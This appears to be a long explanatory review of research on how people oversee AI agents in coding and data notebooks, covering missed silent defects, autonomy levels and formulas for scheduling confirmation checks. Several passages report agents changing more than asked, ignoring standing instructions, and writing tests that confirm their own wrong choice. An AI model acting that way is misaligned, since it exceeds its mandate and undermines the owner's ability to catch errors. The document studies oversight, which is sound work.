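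The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about what was in their code and how it behaved, a large difference by the usual convention. In a second task, everyone extended their own page with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, but did worse once the researchers adjusted for the better code it had started with.

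Even the students who accepted the agent's changes file by file scored below the chatbot group's average on the questions. They averaged 78%, against 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next prompt. These groups had only seven and six students, respectively, and the first group had known more about web programming to begin with.

Neither experiment involved notebooks or lasted longer than a session. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that nobody has shown AI eroding skills across a whole population, and that results vary substantially with how the AI helps. The narrower finding still matters to an agent's owner. People who had just finished a task with an agent knew less about the result than people who had written it themselves, and they would have needed that knowledge to notice something like the missing supplier.

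### What people check, and what they miss

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied whether people catch an agent's mistakes. To help design their experiment, they first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI (students and working professionals) about times when they had accepted its output without much checking.

The interviewees adjusted how much they checked to the stakes, the time available and how well the AI had been doing. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". Some checked less on purpose, while others noticed only afterwards that they had, like the person who discovered that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. Several said they kept busy without thinking about the content, for example by replying "this did not work, fix this" until the result looked right, and one scrolled through YouTube while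 the agent worked.

The main experiment had 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks in a Python editor (not a notebook), using an agent that wrote its code straight into the file. The software then ran checks that participants couldn't see. The researchers had prepared the agent's first answer to each task to be correct, wrong in a way that passed the checks (a silent defect), or wrong in a way that failed them, with a comment pointing out the problem. Everyone saw each version twice, once in each of two rounds. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

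One task was to total the charges for each club member. In the silent version, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants readily spotted faults that made the checks fail, but they resolved only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with available results. After 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

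The researchers traced what people did in each of the 71 cases:

| How the check went | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general terms, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
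| Fixed it another way | 2 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Participants who found the right test usually fixed the problem, so the hard part was deciding what might be wrong, which again requires a theory. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners resolved 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

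Detection rates also varied by task. Participants caught the refund error 75% of the time, but caught code that merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended only 8% of the time. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, so it isn't a general measure of how often people catch agents' errors.

Dissanayake and colleagues hoped other signals would show when someone was really checking. They logged typing, cursor movements and program runs, recorded gaze with smart glasses, and took heart and breathing measurements with a watch. Time on task was the clearest sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though finding and fixing a defect takes time. They also spent 62% of their time not typing when they resolved a defect, compared with 43% when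 they didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

Across all participants, successful tasks had fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per minute, but among people who caught one defect and missed the other, successful tasks had more. The watch's measurements didn't distinguish success from failure, and the pulse readings from the glasses were too noisy to use. On this evidence, a notebook could not use eye movements or heart rate to determine whether users were checking properly.

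People resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their first-round results. The share who did some extra checking stayed at about 91%, so they seem to have improved by checking better, not more often. Everyone received the feedback, so the improvement may have come from either the feedback or practice.

The researchers also suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short while, but the evidence is shaky. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. They resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so if the extra care had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to around 39%. Although the difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty,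 the 9% comes from six people, so chance may well have contributed.

### Overload and disengagement

Participants had time to look, so a backlog can't explain these misses. Each task involved one function, the agent wasn't making a long series of rapid changes, and participants decided when to move on.

An overloaded owner tries to follow the work but can't keep up, while a disengaged owner, like the interviewee watching YouTube, could keep up but has stopped trying. Either may accept the notebook with the second supplier's prices missing. Most of the misses in the 36-person experiment fit neither description well, because in 28 of the 43 the participant made some effort to check but never produced evidence of the defect.

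Disengaging is sometimes reasonable, since reading every line of code for a throwaway chart would waste the time the agent saved. It becomes a problem when the owner misjudges the stakes or the agent's reliability, which is more likely after a run of good results. Some of the students who built the game with an agent saw no need to review its edits because they could preview the page, and one said, "I didn't have to think at all."

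That student's experience differs from the Datalore study, where the group with the agent seemed to find it more mentally demanding than the simpler assistant. Both results can be true if some people try to follow an agent and others don't. The same person may also do both in one session. Someone who starts by reading every change, falls nine actions behind and then sees a plausible chart has a strong incentive to skip the remaining 225 seconds of reading.

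Asking people how they feel won't reliably show whether they are struggling to keep up or have stopped looking, because the students reading Java didn't notice their extra load, and most people who missed a silent defect felt confident. The remedies also differ. An owner who is trying to follow fifteen actions needs fewer changes to read or more time between them. Extra time doesn't help an owner who has stopped looking, who instead needs a reason to examine something specific, such as a note that nobody has tested what happens to refunds.

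## The difference between assisting the user and taking control

An agent assists when the user sets the direction and pace and decides what stays in the notebook. It has taken control when it decides what to change next and when, and the user only watches or reviews. Control also depends on who starts each action and who can stop the work. A user who loses track of the agent may still control it in other ways, such as by stopping it or discarding its work.

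The four questions can have different answers in the same session. The Datalore agent, for example, began a repair only after the user clicked, but it then controlled the pace and the changes, and the user apparently couldn't interrupt it.

When an agent waits for approval before every step, the user sets the pace and can stop the work by refusing. But a user who clicks "accept" without understanding the change has left the decision to the agent. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the students who let edits through by sending the next prompt could have rejected them, but they weren't really choosing what to keep.

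In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and distinguished interruption, which pauses or halts the agent, from takeover, which lets the user do the work directly. They point out that when a user stops an agent, the software also has to either abort the current step or let it finish. In a notebook, aborting can do harm because it doesn't undo changes a cell has already made. For example, if a cell has already raised a shop's prices when the owner presses stop, the prices stay raised.

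Many people seem to want to delegate work while keeping some control. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine of 45 imagined tasks, which ranged from booking travel to suggesting a diagnosis from symptoms. In their written answers, people often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they stayed involved, kept watch or had the final say. The researchers conclude that delegation combines several separate choices: who carries out the task, how closely the person and the agent work together, who leads and who has authority. The answers show what people expect to want, and they may act differently with a real agent.

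### Five roles for the user

Designers often put these arrangements on a single scale. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to work without the user, and argue that developers can choose this level separately from the agent's ability. Developers can, for example, make a very capable agent check with its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task.

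A notebook error shows how the roles differ. Suppose the lamp shop's supplier changes the layout of its price file but not the prices. The owner loads the new file and runs the cell that raises prices by 10%, and Python stops with `KeyError: 'amount'`, because the new file replaces that column with `amount_net` (the price before tax) and `amount_gross` (the price including 20% tax). Switching the code to either column removes the error, but the lamp's price goes from 100 to 110 with `amount_net` and from 120 to 132 with `amount_gross`.

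As an operator, the owner makes the repair and the agent helps on request. The owner reads the error and decides to look at the column names. The agent suggests the rest of the line as they type, but the code runs only when the owner runs it. The owner sees the two names, may ask the agent how the columns differ, and changes the code to use the net price.

As a collaborator, the owner divides the work with the agent. They see a draft plan: list the columns, pick a replacement, update every cell that mentions `amount`, and rerun those cells. They edit the plan so that they pick the column themselves and the agent looks for the other cells. Both then work at the same time. The owner can follow the agent's progress, rewrite its code or take over its part of the job.

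If the owner is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the repair but asks the owner questions, such as which of the file's two price columns the shop uses to set its prices. The owner can also pause the agent or tell it to redo a step. They may not be able to edit the agent's cells directly, in which case they have to send any correction as a message.

A user in the approver role responds to choices the agent has already made. For example, the agent chooses `amount_gross` and asks for permission to put it in the price cell. The user can agree, or refuse and wait for another proposal. But an agent at this level contacts the user only when it can't continue, needs something such as a password, or is about to do something consequential. If the rules don't count editing a cell as consequential, the agent edits it without asking.

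As an observer, the owner sees only a log of the error, the change to `amount_gross` and the new run. They can't answer a question or correct the agent's choice. Their only control is an emergency switch that stops everything the agent is doing. If they press it after the cell has run, the lamp's value stays at 132.

The consultant and the approver each deal with one short message, but only the consultant learns that there were two columns to choose from. An approval request that named both columns would give the approver almost as much say, so the wording of a request can matter as much as the user's official role. Feng and colleagues recognize the danger of "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers, and consider the approver role best for work with many low-stakes decisions. They think the observer role makes sense mainly where the agent's actions can't affect anything outside a closed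 environment. A copy of the notebook with its own kernel and no access to the shop's files would nearly meet that condition.

Real tools don't always fit one level. A person using the Datalore agent was an observer of the repair but could still edit any cell by hand, as a collaborator can. Users can also find it hard to apply the roles to themselves. The draft survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) used the five roles to ask about autonomy. The three people who tested the draft found the options slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a scale from close supervision to independent work.

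Among the 203 developers who took the final survey, the amount of autonomy they gave agents varied more from developer to developer than by type of task. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%), that its approach was wrong or too complicated (54%), and that it had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned an agent about to run a risky or destructive command. A tool that asks permission only for dangerous commands would therefore miss the problems that developers most often reported stepping in to fix. For example, it wouldn't ask before using the gross price.

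### Direct manipulation and delegation

Software designers were arguing about this long before language models. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of MIT debated it at two conferences in 1997, and a magazine published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Shneiderman had coined "direct manipulation" in 1982 for software in which people point at things on the screen and see the effect at once, through small, quick, reversible actions such as dragging a file into a folder. Shneiderman was mainly concerned with responsibility, and argued that people who can predict what their actions will do feel in control and will answer for the results.

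One of Shneiderman's examples was an exploratory analysis of 4,700 young offenders, charted by age and by the number of days they had waited for a decision on their treatment. Some of the dots formed unexpected lines, which the researchers first took for a bug in the program. When they clicked on the dots, they found that the cases came from drug raids. The young people had arrived on the same day, from the same county, on the same charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person might notice in such a chart.

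Maes replied that people had too much to keep track of and would have to delegate some of it. Even if a car had a perfect interface for repairing its engine, Maes would rather leave the job to a mechanic. Maes's group had built a marketplace called Kasbah, where agents bought and sold secondhand goods. A seller could start a sale by telling an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and finish within two months. The agent would then negotiate alone within those limits.

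Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and insisted that users "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman didn't object to hidden automatic adjustments, like those in a car engine, as long as the controls remained predictable. Maes thought they disagreed partly because they had different users in mind. Shneiderman mostly designed for professionals with well-organized data, while Maes wanted to help untrained people deal with the web.

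Maes had also deliberately chosen tasks where mistakes did little harm, such as recommending a web page. A notebook is closer to Shneiderman's cases. Its owner often knows the subject well, the data is usually in tables, and a wrong price can do more harm than a bad recommendation. But an owner with hundreds of cells and several files has the overload that Maes described, so there is still a case for delegation.

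### How much automation data scientists want

Before language-model agents existed, Wang, Weisz and colleagues interviewed 20 data scientists at IBM for *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* (2019). They asked about software that prepares data and builds prediction models automatically. Five had tried such a tool. One of the 20 said, "I hate it, but it is the future." Many liked the idea of a quick first model to improve on, but some worried that newcomers would never learn the basics.

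Some interviewees thought the software optimized for the wrong goal. It searched for the model with the most accurate predictions, but one data scientist often wanted to know which factors were related to an outcome, and why. Another, who worked in healthcare, said hospitals preferred a model from the published literature even when a new one did better. In both cases people wanted something other than accuracy, so more automation wouldn't help.

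The later study, *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2021), measured these preferences by surveying 217 people who had worked on data science projects at a multinational IT company. For each project stage they had taken part in, respondents chose among five levels of automation: none, human-directed automation, human-directed automation with system suggestions, system-directed automation, and full automation.

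Averaged across the stages, 42% wanted the system to make suggestions while a person directed the work, 22% wanted the system to direct, 14% wanted full automation, and the remaining 22% or so chose the two lowest levels. People wanted the least automation when setting a project's goals, and full automation was most popular for deploying a finished model. Subject experts and non-technical staff generally wanted more automation than data scientists, perhaps because they had less interest in making the technical choices themselves.

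Wang and colleagues concluded that systems covering a whole project should always keep a person involved. The survey supports a weaker claim about what volunteers from one company preferred in May 2020, when most of them still did this work without automation. Only 75 people finished the questionnaire. Few wanted full automation, but 36% wanted the system either to direct the work or to do all of it.

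*How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026) classified the prompts participants sent to a language model while repairing faulty database queries written in SQL. Of these prompts, 41.2% asked for help understanding the query or the task, 33.1% asked for a limited step, and 25.7% asked the model to find the error, fix the query or revise the solution. In about three-quarters of the prompts, people kept the diagnosis and the repair for themselves. However, these shares can understate how much work people handed over, because one request to fix everything can replace ten smaller ones.

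### Control before the agent starts

A user can also exercise control before an agent acts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The interviews covered general software work rather than notebooks. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

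Developers set limits through prompts, settings and files of standing instructions. One kept a deny list, which names things the agent must not do, to stop it from deleting anything in certain places. Another called the instruction file "the most important asset" and kept improving it. One developer, however, used the default settings.

Planning took more discussion. Developers drafted a plan with the agent, questioned parts of it and split the job into pieces small enough to test separately. If the agent kept misunderstanding the task, one developer wrote the central code by hand and gave it to the agent as a guide.

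The developers seldom watched the agent work. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly, so a glance or a final review seemed enough. Intervening partway through didn't always help. One developer found that correcting the agent didn't get it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

These developers gave up control of the pace but tried to keep control of the direction by making important decisions early. The lamp shop's owner could do the same by telling the agent to base all prices on the net amount and to reload the file before running the price cell again. The agent would then use the right column and avoid raising the prices twice. But the owner has to foresee both problems, and the agent may not follow the instructions. One developer said an agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off "on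 a tangent", and several felt they had little control over what it did.

Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews were in July and August 2025. Agents can now work alone for much longer, so a habit of glancing at short tasks may not suit current agents. Planning probably matters more as tasks get longer, because the agent makes more decisions before anyone looks at the result.

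### Taking part in decisions or testing the result

People who want to take part in decisions as the agent makes them argue that early choices shape everything that follows. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had learned to "not completely go hands-off", because an agent could make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. Another read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how the code worked, and checking at the end that the program ran wouldn't teach them that. This reason is similar to Shneiderman's argument about responsibility.

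The case for delegation is that constant checking uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. The developer who warned against going hands-off also said that judging every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". That developer had started writing detailed specifications instead. A third developer said nobody would have to look at the code at all if people took full responsibility for the tests and the specification captured exactly what the product needed.

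*Data Science in the Age of AI* (Linacre, 2026) similarly argues from experience that people can safely delegate larger tasks when the agent has better ways to check its own work. Linacre develops Splink, a Python package that finds records referring to the same person or thing. In one example, an agent spent an hour looking for ways to make Splink faster without changing its results. It sped up the Python part by 25% with 15 extra lines of code, and Splink still passed its existing tests. In another, an agent translated a function from one programming language to another, then compared the two versions on thousands of words. These examples are one person's successes, so they don't show how often the method fails.

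This approach suits routine repair because the goal stays the same. The owner of the lamp notebook wants the table they had before, with prices 10% higher. They can write down in advance that the lamp should cost 100 before the increase and 110 after it, and that no products should disappear. The agent can try any edit, and these checks will reject the gross price. Approving each edit separately would add little, unless the owner wants to learn from the repair. About half of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill.

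The quality of the check matters a great deal. A test that checks only whether the cell runs would pass with the gross price, and the missed defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that owners may not think of a better test. Leaving the tests to the agent doesn't solve this, because an agent that has wrongly chosen the gross price may write a test that expects 132.

Exploratory analysis is harder to delegate in this way. Suppose the owner wants to know whether higher prices caused a fall in lamp sales. A chart shows that sales fell in only one region. The owner remembers that the warehouse there closed for a week, and now wants to look at late deliveries instead of prices. No test written before the chart could have shown that the question should change. An agent working alone might have gone on to build a careful model of how prices affect sales, and its code could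 have passed every test.

In this kind of work, deciding what to ask next is a large part of the job, so the owner needs to take part. The agent can load the sales file, join it to the price table and draw the chart without approval for each step, because someone can check the results and repeated prompts would interrupt the owner's thinking. But the owner needs to see the chart before the agent starts on the model. Research can need a lot of steering even when the goal is measurable. Linacre had test data and a clear target, but still needed about 20 prompts to have an agent develop a better way to match names that sound alike.

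A task can also change from one kind to the other while the agent is working. While looking for the missing column, the agent might find that half the products in the new file have no price. It could fill the gaps with last month's prices and pass the owner's checks. But the supplier may have stopped selling those products, and the owner would want to know that before the agent continued.

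## When an agent should stop and ask for confirmation

An agent should stop for a surprise like the missing prices, but if it stopped for every surprise, it would save the notebook's owner little work. Researchers have proposed two kinds of rule for choosing when to stop. Under the older kind, the agent considers each decision separately and weighs how likely the user is to want an action against the harm of a wrong choice. The newer kind spreads confirmation points, planned pauses for the user to check the work so far, over a whole series of steps.

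### Act, ask or do nothing

A rule for whether an agent should ask before a single action came two years after the debate between Shneiderman and Maes, in Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz argued for combining direct manipulation with automation instead of choosing between them. His example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want a calendar entry for it. Based on that estimate, it filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

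LookOut took the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

- acting is worth *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)
- doing nothing is worth *p* × *u*(nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(nothing, unwanted)

Acting becomes the better choice once *p* passes the point where the two are equal. Solving for that point gives:

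threshold = *L* / (*L* + *B*)

Here *L* is the loss from acting when the user didn't want it, *u*(nothing, unwanted) − *u*(act, unwanted), and *B* is the benefit of acting when they did, *u*(act, wanted) − *u*(nothing, wanted). The larger *L* is relative to *B*, the more likely it must be that the user wants the action before the software should act.

An agent working in a notebook might find 40 sales that look like duplicates and have to decide whether to delete them. On a scale from 0 to 1, deleting true duplicates and leaving real sales alone are each worth 1, deleting real sales is worth 0, and leaving duplicates in place is worth 0.5 because the owner can still remove them later. The loss from deleting real sales, *L*, is therefore 1, and the benefit of deleting true duplicates, *B*, is 0.5, so the agent should delete the rows only if it is more than two-thirds sure they are duplicates.

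Horvitz added asking as a third option with its own utilities. Suppose asking always leads to the right outcome, but the effort of answering lowers its utility by 0.1, to 0.9. The agent should then do nothing when *p* is below 20%, delete when *p* is above 90%, and ask in between. If the owner is concentrating on something else and a question lowers the utility by 0.3 instead, the agent should ask only when *p* is between 60% and 70%.

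Language models can now estimate such probabilities for a much wider range of requests. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had a model assign a probability to each thing the user might want, then predict how the answer to a question would change its best action. The model asked only if the expected gain exceeded a penalty for asking. The paper tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, with several penalty sizes. In 18 of 20 conditions, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative.

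### Why a series of steps needs a different rule

Dong and colleagues' method looks one question ahead, and Horvitz's rule accounts for only the current decision. But in a notebook, a step also affects everything the agent later builds on it.

If an agent takes ten steps, each depending on the one before, and gets each step right 90% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is about 35% (0.9^10). Yet with the two-thirds threshold from the duplicates example, the agent would never stop to ask. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because all ten steps look equally safe, so any single threshold stops the agent either at every step or at none. The value of a check after the fourth step also depends on whether the owner checked after the third, and on when they will next look.

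Errors carry forward in notebooks. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) tested agents in sessions of about 33 requests, using a Jupyter kernel that kept its variables throughout. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a session and the last. Among the errors specific to long sessions, the most common were cascades, in which the current step was sound but used a wrong result from an earlier one. Newer models would probably score higher than the five tested, but a correct step that uses a wrong table still gives a wrong answer.

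### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treated deciding when an agent should ask for confirmation as a scheduling problem, where the best schedule gets a task finished correctly in the least time. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents, none of which ran in a notebook. The tasks were planning a trip, filling an online cart with pizza ingredients, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing Overcooked, a cooking game.

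Participants checked every step of the first task and only the end result of the others. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself". Some agents let people take over at any time, but six participants said they were still unsure when to look.

People dealt with errors in much the same way across the tasks. They first checked the result against what they had wanted. If it looked wrong, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. They then corrected the agent by explaining the mistake, and the agent redid the work from that step onward. People checked the result in all 40 sessions, went on to diagnosis in 35 and reached correction in 33.

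The researchers turned this cycle into a formula for the time a user can expect to spend. If the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*, the expected remaining time is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c*(*j*) + *S*(*i*, *j*) × *V*(*j*) + the sum, for every *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of *F*(*i*, *m*) × [*D*(*i*, *m*) + *k*(*m*) + *R*(*m*, *j*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
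|---|---|
| *c*(*j*) | time to confirm the work at step *j* |
| *S*(*i*, *j*) | probability that every step from *i* + 1 to *j* is right: their success probabilities multiplied together |
| *V*(*j*) | expected remaining time from a verified step *j* with the best choice of next check |
| *m* | the first wrong step |
| *F*(*i*, *m*) | probability that *m* is the first wrong step: the success probabilities of the steps between *i* and *m*, multiplied by the failure probability of *m* |
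| *D*(*i*, *m*) | time to inspect each step from *i* + 1 to *m* |
| *k*(*m*) | time to tell the agent how to correct step *m* |
| *R*(*m*, *j*) | time for the agent to redo steps *m* to *j* |

Checking always takes the user time. If the work is right, they continue from step *j*. If it is wrong, they also spend time diagnosing the error, correcting it and redoing the steps. They then continue from the step before the error, because the redone steps may fail again. The formula leaves out each step's first run, which takes the same time under any schedule. It can also leave out *k*(*m*) when comparing schedules, since someone has to correct every error eventually.

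Working backwards from the end gives the best schedule. After the last step has passed its check, no work remains, so *V* is 0. With one step left, the only option is to check after it. With two steps left, the agent can check after each step or only at the end, and the calculation keeps the option with the lower *V*. It continues this way back to the start, reusing the results it already has. A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, but this method needs only 136 values of *T*.

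### Two cells by hand

A notebook with two cells is small enough to work through on paper. Each cell succeeds with probability 0.9. Confirming takes 1 unit of time, and so does inspecting one cell during diagnosis. Redoing a cell also takes 1 unit at first.

Start with the second cell, once the owner has verified the first. Only the final check remains. It costs 1, and one time in ten the owner also pays 1 for diagnosis and 1 for the rerun, then faces the same situation again:

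*V*(1) = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *V*(1)), so *V*(1) = 1.33

If the owner checks only at the end, there are two ways to fail. The first cell is wrong with probability 0.1, which means inspecting one cell and redoing two. The first cell is right and the second wrong with probability 0.09, which means inspecting two and redoing one. Calling the total *E*:

*E* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + *E*) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33), so *E* = 1.88

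If the owner checks after each cell, calling the total *B*:

*B* = 1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *B*), so *B* = 2.67

Checking only at the end is clearly better. The result changes when redoing a cell costs 10 units:

| Cost of redoing a cell | Check at the end only | Check after each cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 4.88 | 4.67 |

These totals assume the owner keeps the same plan after an error. The full formula lets them switch to the better plan, which lowers the two losing figures slightly, to 2.59 and 4.86.

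A check between the two cells is more useful when the second cell is the slow one. The check adds one inspection, counted as one unit, in the 90% of cases where the first cell is right. It saves one inspection in the 9% of cases where only the second cell is wrong, so on average it adds 0.81 units. In the 10% of cases where the first cell is wrong, the check catches the error before the second cell runs on bad data. The check is therefore worthwhile when a tenth of the time needed to redo the second cell exceeds 0.81 units, which means the redo takes more than 8.1 units. The time needed to redo the first cell makes no difference, because the agent has to redo a wrong first cell with or without the check.

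An owner should check before a long-running cell. If the lamp shop's first cell joins sales to prices in a few seconds and the second trains a sales forecast for 40 minutes, that means checking after the join. A 30-second check saves time on average only if the next cell runs longer than about four minutes. With a more reliable agent, one that succeeds on 99% of cells, that threshold rises to 49 minutes.

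### Spacing checks over a longer task

A rough rule for longer tasks follows from the same costs. Suppose errors are rare and the steps are alike. A longer gap between checks spreads the cost of each check over more steps, but an error then leaves more steps to inspect and redo. On average it sits about halfway through the gap. The cheapest gap, in steps, is roughly:

√(2 × cost of a check ÷ (error rate × cost of inspecting and redoing one step))

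If a check takes 30 seconds, inspecting a step takes 10, and redoing it takes 20, an agent that errs in 10% of steps needs a check every four or five steps. An agent that errs in 1% of steps needs one about every 14 steps, so making a tenth as many errors still leaves about a third as many checks.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived an exact formula of this square-root kind, related to one that operators of large computers use to decide how often a program should save its state. They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and it identified the most efficient interval between checks for every level of checking overhead they tried. A program did the checking, so the result supports the arithmetic but doesn't show how people behave.

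The gaps between checks needn't be equal. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, proved that if each review takes more effort than the one before, the best schedule puts checks closer together early on and never shortens the gap afterward. This happens when the user rereads a growing document each time. If reviewing takes negligible effort, the gaps should be nearly equal.

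Luo and Ding tested the timing of three reviews in ten-part tasks, using AI models as writer, reviewer and judge. Web pages scored 7.74 out of 10 for quality with reviews after parts 1, 3 and 6, compared with 6.58 with reviews after parts 7, 8 and 9, and 4.36 with no reviews. Evenly spread reviews gave a score of 7.56, but with only ten pages tested, the difference between that and 7.74 is too small to show which schedule is better. For sections of research papers, every schedule with three reviews scored about 5, so timing mainly affected how much the reviewer had to read.

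An owner who reads only the new cells at each pause avoids the rising cost and has less reason to concentrate checks at the start. Xu and colleagues measured falling accuracy, which is a reason to check more often later. Zhou and colleagues' method can account for such differences because it allows each step its own success rate and costs. In one simulation, they placed four steps with a 75% success rate among more reliable ones, and the best schedule moved more of its checks there.

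Someone still has to supply those success rates, and an agent's overall accuracy is not enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Intuition may not be enough either. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' research considered filling a shopping cart trivial and expected few interruptions, although the agent often failed at it.

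### The comparison with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedule against checking only at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university community for sessions of about 15 minutes. The agent was simulated with a prepared series of screens, so everyone saw the same errors and waited equally long for each step. It filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 and played Overcooked in 16. Each participant did all three kinds of task under both arrangements, with different content but an error at the same point. They also did one run without an error.

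Tasks took 13.54% less time on average with the intermediate checks (229 seconds) than when people checked only at the end (265 seconds). The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. People spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps. The agent also had less work to redo.

Nearly all the benefit of intermediate checks came when the error was near the start. The checks cut the time by about 29% for early errors and by about 2% for errors in the middle. For late errors, they added 4.5% to the time because the earlier checks had found nothing.

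Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, 7 preferred a single check at the end, and 2 had no preference. 77% disagreed that the pauses had disrupted their work. But the participants had nothing else to do while the agent ran, so a user interrupted during another task might answer differently.

The 13.54% figure probably overstates the saving in ordinary use, because every run in the comparison contained an error. At the assumed success rates, about a third of real runs would contain none, and the intermediate checks would only slow those down. The saving would be larger in runs with several errors, but the experiment didn't include any.

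The experiment also doesn't show that people need a carefully calculated schedule, because it compared that schedule only with a single check at the end. In separate simulations with varying numbers of randomly placed checks, the best random schedule used the same number of checks as the calculated one and was only slightly slower. For tasks made of similar steps, then, getting the number of checks about right matters more than placing each one exactly. Placement matters more in a notebook with one 40-minute cell, because a check just before that cell is far more useful than one just after it.

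### How well the assumptions fit a notebook

The schedule needs a list of steps, but a notebook agent's list keeps changing as it works. Zhou and colleagues suggest recalculating whenever the plan changes, but this still requires guessing how many steps remain and how long they will take. Pausing at each meaningful change to the notebook avoids that guess.

Their model also assumes that a step is either right or wrong. Two of the eight people they first watched missed a mistake in a hotel booking, partly because the mistake was debatable. The agent had sometimes chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport.

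Data analysis involves many such choices. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI agents analyze the same data nearly 5,000 times across three research questions, and a separate AI auditor rejected about a third of the runs as unsound. One question was whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Even the runs that passed the audit produced effects in different directions, because the agents had made different but defensible choices about which variables and survey years to include. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), in which 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about a stock market fund, notes that many empirical questions have no single best specification.

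At such a point, asking the owner whether the work is correct doesn't help much. An error in a formula calls for a check, but someone checking an analysis of the years 2000 to 2020 may find nothing wrong with it and never learn that starting in 1990 would have reversed the answer. The agent should name the alternatives and ask which one the owner wants. Horvitz's rule is better suited to deciding when that question is worth asking.

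Zhou and colleagues also assume that a check finds any error in the work so far. But in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people resolved only 39% of silent defects. If the owner in the two-cell example caught 39% of errors at the middle check and all of them at the final one, the slow cell would have to take about 22 units, rather than 8.1, for the middle check to be worthwhile. A missed error can also mislead the owner later. The model treats every step before a passed check as correct, so someone who follows it will search only the cells after that check, even though the error is in an earlier one.

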